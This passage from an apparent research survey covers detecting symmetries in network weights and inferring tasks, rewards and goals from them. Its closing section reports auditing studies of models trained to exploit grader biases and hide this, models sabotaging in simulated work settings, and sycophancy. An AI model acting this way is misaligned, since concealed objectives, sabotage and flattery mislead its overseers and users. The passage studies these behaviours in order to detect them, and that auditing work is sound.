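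*LieStoNet* (2026) also determines the number of generators, but learns them from data on systems that evolve partly at random. It relies on a complete set of generators being closed, meaning that for any two generators A and B, AB − BA must be a combination of generators in the set. For example, the generators for rotation about the x and y axes produce the one for the z axis, so the first two alone are not a complete set. The loss for violating closure was consistently lowest when the number of generators was correct.

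*Interpretable Discovery of One-parameter Subgroups* (2025) and *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) find the symmetry while training the predictor, so their methods cannot be used on a network already trained in the ordinary way. *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) instead trains a separate network to estimate a function's generators from a finite number of observations, and tests it on synthetic data and simulated physics.

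Van der Linden and colleagues take a similar approach to discrete symmetries. Each layer in their networks learns a set of base weights and several matrices that rearrange them. Each matrix has nonnegative entries, and its rows and columns each add up to 1, so it is a mixture of permutations. If the data have a clear symmetry, the matrices approach actual permutations, and the layer contains an orbit of rearranged copies of the base weights. The method worked on image benchmarks without the group being specified in advance, but it works only because the architecture provides these matrices.

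A search can also find symmetries unrelated to the task. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026), for example, looks for parameter symmetries.

### Freedom left by a partial task

In November 2026, Ersoy and colleagues proposed using the freedom that remains in a network's weights to detect what the network has learned. A task that specifies only some features of a function leaves the others free to vary, and they call these freedoms contingent symmetries. Unlike parameter symmetries, contingent symmetries can change the network's function, and each new requirement removes some of them.

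Their simplest example has four weights and the output

a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂.

The target is 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, and its two coefficients are the features the network has to learn. If the task specifies only the first coefficient, a₂ and b₂ can take any values, but if it also specifies the second, a₂b₂ must equal 0.8.

This change is visible in the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights affects the distribution of the observations. Its eigenvalue is zero for a change that the observations cannot reveal. With aᵢ = bᵢ in each pair, an exact fit of both coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the eigenvalues are:

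| Coefficients specified | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| First only | 2.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Both | 2.4, 1.6, 0, 0 |

Each new requirement makes one more eigenvalue positive. The last two stay at zero because of parameter symmetries, such as doubling a₁ and halving b₁, which leave the function unchanged. Ersoy and colleagues proved that the same count holds for nonlinear models that fit the task exactly, if the requirements are independent and the features vary smoothly with the weights.

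The curvature of the training loss is a less reliable guide. Weight decay with a strength of 0.3 gives the two parameter symmetries a curvature of 0.6 each, although their Fisher eigenvalues remain zero. Someone who looked only at the curvature would conclude that the task determines all four directions, when it determines only two.

Weight decay can still help locate the features. In this example, strong weight decay suppresses both coefficients. As the decay weakens, the first coefficient appears at a strength of 1.2 and the second at 0.8. This sweep does not require a description of the symmetry group. Earlier studies observed similar sequences of transitions in nonlinear networks.

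Ersoy and colleagues have not yet tracked the Fisher matrix during the training of a nonlinear network, which they call the natural next experiment. The simple count also fails for some transitions between solutions. In a linear network with one hidden layer, three inputs and three outputs, learning the first feature makes five eigenvalues positive, and learning the second adds three more. Even where the method works, it identifies directions in which the task constrains the weights but does not directly identify a transformation of the inputs, so finding the task symmetry would require a further step.

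### Which methods need a candidate

Most methods that have worked on large models test for a symmetry that the researcher specifies in advance.

| Method | Needed in advance | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication table | Equivalent inputs, number of elements and sizes of irreps | Groups with up to eight elements |
| Energy of irreps | The group and the element each symbol represents | One-layer networks |
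| LieGG | A family of linear transformations | Small networks, including digit classifiers |
| Learned permutations | An architecture with adjustable permutations | Image benchmarks |
| Fisher eigenvalues | No group, but a model of the observations | Linear networks |
| Circuit coordinates | The task and its symmetries | Transformers with 32 million parameters |
| Projection onto invariant matrices | The group and its action on the words | A language model with 123 billion parameters |
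| Symmetry score for attention | The swap of two tokens | Language models with up to 405 billion parameters |

The search methods have therefore worked best on simple data with continuous transformations. Researchers can test a large language model for a suspected symmetry, but none of these methods has recovered a complete unknown symmetry group from such a model's weights.

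## What a detected symmetry says about the task or objective

Suppose a network answers correctly, but we don't know what task it has learned. If its answers have a symmetry, the task must have that symmetry too. We can therefore rule out every candidate task that lacks it, but we need other evidence to choose among the rest.

A small example shows how far this takes us. A binary operation on the symbols 0, 1 and 2 is a table of nine answers, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible operations. With numbers counted modulo 3, symmetries reduce the choice as follows:

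| Known symmetry | Operations that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 19,683 |
| Swapping the inputs leaves the answer unchanged | 729 |
| Raising the first input by one raises the answer by one | 27 |
| Both | 3 |

The last three operations are a + b, a + b + 1 and a + b + 2. One known answer, such as the one for 0 and 0, is enough to tell which of them the network has learned.

Inferring a task's symmetry from a network's symmetry depends on the network's answers being correct. If the answers are exactly symmetric under swapping the two inputs but only 99 per cent of them are correct, the task could still break the symmetry on up to 2 per cent of the input pairs. For example, a commutative architecture gives symmetric answers even on a non-commutative task, so some of its answers are wrong.

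Structure in the weights is evidence about the task only if the network's answers depend on it. For example, a language model can represent the months in a circle, but the circle comes from the statistics of text and does not show that the model's task is to add months.

### Multiplication modulo 7

Multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 7 is addition modulo 6 with the numbers relabelled, just as multiplication modulo 13 is clock addition. Starting from 1 and multiplying by 3 each time gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. If we place the numbers on a circle in this order, multiplying them adds their angles:

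| Angle | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Multiplication modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

For example, 3 and 5 are at 60 and 300 degrees. Their angles add up to a full turn, which is the position of 1, and 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. In the other row, the numbers at those positions are 1 and 5, and 1 + 5 = 0. Someone who saw only six evenly spaced points and a network that adds their angles could not tell which operation the network performs.

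Six given symbols can form 360 different operation tables with the structure of addition modulo 6. Knowing the order of the symbols around the circle narrows these to six, one for each symbol that could be the identity. For example, if the order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the operation takes a and b to ab modulo 7 when the identity is 1, and to 5ab modulo 7 when the identity is 3.

The output layer determines which of the six functions the network computes, because its weights also give every possible answer an angle. If the answer 1 is at 0 degrees, the network computes ab. If the answer 5 is at 0 degrees instead and the other answers follow in the same order, it computes 5ab.

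The output layer can also read something other than the sum of the angles. With the answer 1 at 0 degrees, the inputs 3 and 5 give:

| What the output layer reads | Angle | Answer | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the angles | 0° | 1 | a × b |
| First angle minus second | 120° | 2 | a ÷ b |
| Second angle minus first | 240° | 4 | b ÷ a |

All three operations can share the same hidden layer. As in modular addition, squaring produces one wave for the sum of the angles and another for their difference. If the input phases are independent and evenly spread, the output weights can isolate either wave.

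Reading all of this from the weights means working out the function itself. Running the network may be quicker. If we know the order of the symbols and that the network adds their angles, one answer is enough to choose among the six tables. Even if we know the complete function, we can't tell from it which method the network uses, since the Clock and the Pizza compute the same sums from the same circles. Less detailed evidence leaves more candidates. For example, the dihedral and dicyclic groups have the same character table, so the table alone can't distinguish them.

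### One function with many geometries

The circle itself may be hard to find, because networks that compute the same function can arrange their inputs differently. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies this in networks with one hidden layer. It describes a network's geometry by the inner products of the hidden activations for each pair of inputs.

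They proved that a broad class of parameter symmetries can affect the hidden activations in only three ways: adding features, duplicating them and rescaling them. Adding a feature can greatly change the angles between activations. Suppose the hidden activations for two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Adding a neuron that outputs 3 for both inputs and has an output weight of zero leaves the network's answers the same, but it turns the activations into (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), whose cosine similarity is 0.9.

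Theiss and colleagues gave an example with XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. By adding neurons, they obtained networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated geometries. Other networks computed different functions despite having highly correlated geometries.

The freedom grows with the network's width. For ten test inputs in general position, which requires at least nine input coordinates, 44 neurons beyond the minimum can bring the correlation with any chosen geometry arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. In that case, a similarity score is no evidence about the function unless we know something about how training set the weights.

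Theiss and colleagues also suggest avoiding this problem by comparing only the networks with the smallest total squared weight for their function. In a ReLU neuron, the function fixes the product of the incoming and outgoing weights' lengths. If the product is 4, lengths of 1 and 4 give a total squared weight of 1 + 16 = 17, while lengths of 2 and 2 give 8. Idle neurons add to the total without affecting the function, so minimizing the total removes them. Under certain conditions, which the XOR solutions meet, only one geometry remains, and it weights each feature according to its contribution to the function.

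Weight decay favours such networks, so geometry should be more informative after strong weight decay. But the theorem describes the minimum and does not show that training reaches it.

### When the symmetry itself leaves the geometry open

A symmetric task can create the same ambiguity without any idle neurons. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) considered four ReLU neurons whose preferred directions on a circle are 90 degrees apart. If the whole set is rotated by any angle φ, a suitably adjusted output layer still recovers the input direction perfectly, so a task that treats all directions alike does not favor any particular φ.

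For the four inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the inner products between the neurons' responses are:

| Inputs compared | General formula | φ = 0° | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 degrees apart | sin φ · cos φ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 180 degrees apart | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two equally good networks can therefore look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks trained on images, and showed that continued training can make the geometry drift without changing the function. The task removes the ambiguity only if it breaks the symmetry, for example by giving the four main compass directions a special meaning.

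This is a bigger problem for comparing networks than for detecting the symmetry. In this example, the matrix of inner products is circulant for every φ, and rotating the input by 90 degrees always permutes the neurons in the same way. A test for those patterns would give the same result for both columns of the table, while comparing the entries directly would show that the columns differ.

### Readers that depend on how the weights are written

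Parameter symmetries can also mislead a program that has learned to identify tasks from weights. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, trained several such programs on small ReLU networks that each encoded an image of one of six shapes, which the programs had to name. They then reordered and rescaled the networks' neurons without changing the encoded images.

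| What the program reads | Original weights | Rewritten weights |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 24.2% |
| The set of neurons, ignoring their order | 96.7% | 20.0% |
| Statistics of normalised weights | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| The encoded image at 81 points | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing would score about 17 per cent. Ignoring the order of the neurons did not help, because the program still relied on their scale. Normalising the weights solved the problem. A high score on ordinary trained networks therefore does not show that such a program has recognised the function.

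Another remedy is to train the model that reads the weights on extra copies of each network with the neurons reordered. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, trained 60,000 image classifiers, each to recognise one of 1,000 classes, and a separate model to name the class from the weights that training had changed. The right class was among this model's ten best guesses 47 per cent of the time. Adding the reordered copies raised this to 86.2 per cent, and the first guess was right 71.3 per cent of the time. The model was trained on labelled examples of every possible class, which someone investigating an unknown objective would not have.

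### Weight changes that look alike under every objective

Some patterns in the weights are weak evidence about the objective because every objective produces them. *The Geometry of Learning* by Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examines how training changes a language model's query and key matrices. These matrices read from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

Each token contributes a matrix δaᵀ to the gradient of a layer's weights, where a is the layer's input for that token and δ measures how the loss changes with the layer's output. The objective affects δ, but every row of the matrix is a multiple of a, so when most inputs lie near a few directions, the changes to the query and key matrices tend to lie mostly along those directions, whatever the objective.

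To test this, Ruscio and Thompson trained copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, in three ways. For each matrix, they measured the share of the change that lay in 50 chosen directions and compared it with the share expected for a random change.

| Training objective | Query and key matrices, main input directions | Output matrices, main prediction directions |
|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | 6.91 | 1.42 |
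| Imitate preferred answers | 3.52 | 1.42 |
| Prefer better answers to worse ones | 3.74 | 1.42 |

The output matrices write into the residual stream, and the prediction directions are those that most affect the scores for the next token. The higher value for ordinary text may not reflect the objective, because the researchers used the same text collection to choose the input directions. The third kind of training also had little effect on the model's preferences, so the experiment does not compare three fully learned objectives.

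The similarity has exceptions. One language model trained to give related texts similar vectors scored 1.71 for its output matrices, whereas models given alignment training scored between 1.03 and 1.21. The symmetry of attention matrices also usually distinguishes models trained to fill in words from those trained to predict the next token. A pattern helps identify an objective only if the other candidate objectives produce different versions of it. Researchers can check this by training the same network on each objective.

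### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Goals raise a further difficulty. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the numerical reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to the reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. The simplest is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another, which was already well known, is potential shaping:

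R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ can assign any number to each state, except that it must be zero wherever the task ends. Suppose an agent has to walk from a starting room through a doorway to a coin, where the task ends. Let γ = ½, and let Φ be 2 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Start to doorway | 0 | 1 |
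| Stay at the doorway | 0 | −1 |
| Doorway back to start | 0 | −2 |
| Doorway to coin | 1 | −1 |

The shaped reward is positive for reaching the doorway and negative for taking the coin. Yet walking straight to the coin earns a total of ½ under both the original and shaped rewards (0 + ½ · 1 and 1 − ½ · 1), and it is the best plan under both. Waiting at the doorway is no better, because the repeated penalties for waiting eventually cancel the reward for getting there.

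If an action's result is partly random, we can also move reward between its possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. For instance, if an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, the reward can be 1 in both rooms, or 2 in one and 0 in the other.

The full set of changes that preserve the best behaviour is larger still. We may assign any value Ψ(s) to each state, as long as the new reward satisfies

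average of R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is one of the best actions in state s. If Ψ is zero everywhere, one permitted reward is 0 for every best action and −1 for every other action. This reward penalises any departure from the best behaviour and has no other content.

Skalse and colleagues proved that even knowing all the best actions in every state cannot narrow the reward down further. An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more, if the frequency of each mistake depends in a known way on how much expected reward it loses. Even then, rewards that differ only by potential shaping or S′-redistribution cannot be told apart. Knowing the long-run reward that the agent expects from each action would also remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping, which is one reason to look inside the network.

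The ambiguity is harmless if the environment never changes, since all the remaining rewards make the same actions optimal, but it matters when the agent moves to a new environment. If a door was always locked during training, the agent's behaviour there doesn't constrain the reward for walking through it. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the effects of actions change, S′-redistribution can give the average reward in the new environment any value.

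Symmetric behaviour therefore does not rule out an asymmetric reward. Suppose the starting room has a left and a right doorway, each leading to a coin. Setting Φ to 2 at the left doorway and 0 everywhere else makes the reward asymmetric, but both routes still earn ½. Behaviour can rule out a goal only if every reward that expresses that goal favours actions other than those observed.

### Reaching the coin or going right

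*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describes agents whose training did not distinguish between two goals. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

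The number of coins collected can be misleading, because many lie along the agent's path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, an agent trained in this way reached 59.13 per cent of the moved coins, while a baseline agent reached 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding hazards.

We can describe the possible goals by their symmetries. In the training levels, "reach the coin", "go right" and "reach the end wall" all recommend running to the right, but they respond differently to changes in the level:

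| Change to the level | Reach the coin | Go right | Reach the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the coin | Follows the coin | No change | No change |
| Make the end wall passable | No change | Runs through it | Stops at the wall |
| Mirror the whole level | Left and right swap | Still runs right | Left and right swap |

Langosco and colleagues made the first two changes. The agent usually ignored the moved coin, which counts against "reach the coin" but is consistent with the other two goals. It ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it came to a passable one, which leaves "go right" as the remaining goal.

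The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward during training. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and its estimates hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. The critic had therefore learned a different goal from the part of the agent that chose the actions, so the agent had no single objective.

The mirror test is a hypothetical example. Suppose an agent runs right with probability 0.9 in some position. In the mirrored position, an agent that seeks the coin should run left with probability 0.9, while one that has learned to go right should still run right. We could also look for the symmetry in the weights, where the detectors for a coin on the left and a coin on the right should be mirror images, with matching connections to the actions "left" and "right".

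Failing this test would be hard to interpret, because an agent that never had to run left in training might have the coin as its goal but lack the skill to reach it. Passing would be more informative because it would rule out "go right" as the goal, though the goal could still be "reach the end wall".

A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that a goal can be just as ambiguous when position is irrelevant. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Training had never varied the target's shape or colour, so it was consistent with both "find something yellow", which is invariant under changes of shape, and "find a line", which is invariant under changes of colour.

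More varied training can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them elsewhere.

### How audits look for hidden objectives

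No published audit of a large model appears to have used a task symmetry to identify the model's objective. Audits have instead relied on conversations with the model, searches of its training data and tools that examine its internal activity.

The best-known example is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to discover the objective, and *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three succeeded. According to a Google DeepMind survey, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without this access failed. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public version of the model for testing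 other methods.

Later audits automated much of the work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that tools for interpreting activations and searching training data were key to winning the same game. *AuditBench* extended the comparison to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Anthropic reports in its summary that the most effective tools overall used another model to write varied prompts, and that tools for looking inside the model helped mainly with easier cases. *Gram* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, also relied on observing behaviour. It placed the models in 17 simulated work settings that gave them an incentive to sabotage, and they misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs.

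A few studies work from weights alone. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains networks to predict which mixture of texts a small language model was trained on and whether it was fine-tuned. Its method accounts for parameter symmetries, so reordering the model's neurons does not change the predictions, but it does not use symmetries of the task.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) comes closest to auditing objectives from weights alone. Kundu gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of two versions of Gemma 3 270M, one of them trained to be sycophantic (to tell users what they want to hear). Claude could do calculations on the weights but could not run the models. It picked the sycophantic version in all six attempts, whereas GPT-6 Astra had failed all four attempts in an earlier study of different models. Picking which of two models has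 a known trait is much easier than finding an unknown objective.

In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude received the middle layers of three small transformers, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. In all 15 attempts, Claude found the induction head, which copies repeated patterns, but named English as the training language. Induction heads work the same way whichever symbols the text contains, so finding one cannot show which of the three languages a model was trained on.

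Sycophancy can be described as a broken symmetry. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the correct answer is the same whether the user believes it is Sydney or Canberra. An honest model's answer should be invariant to the user's belief, while a sycophantic model's answer should follow it. An auditor could test this by running the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated belief, or look for weights that carry the user's opinion to the answer. For an unknown objective, the auditor would first have to guess which change to the prompt matters.
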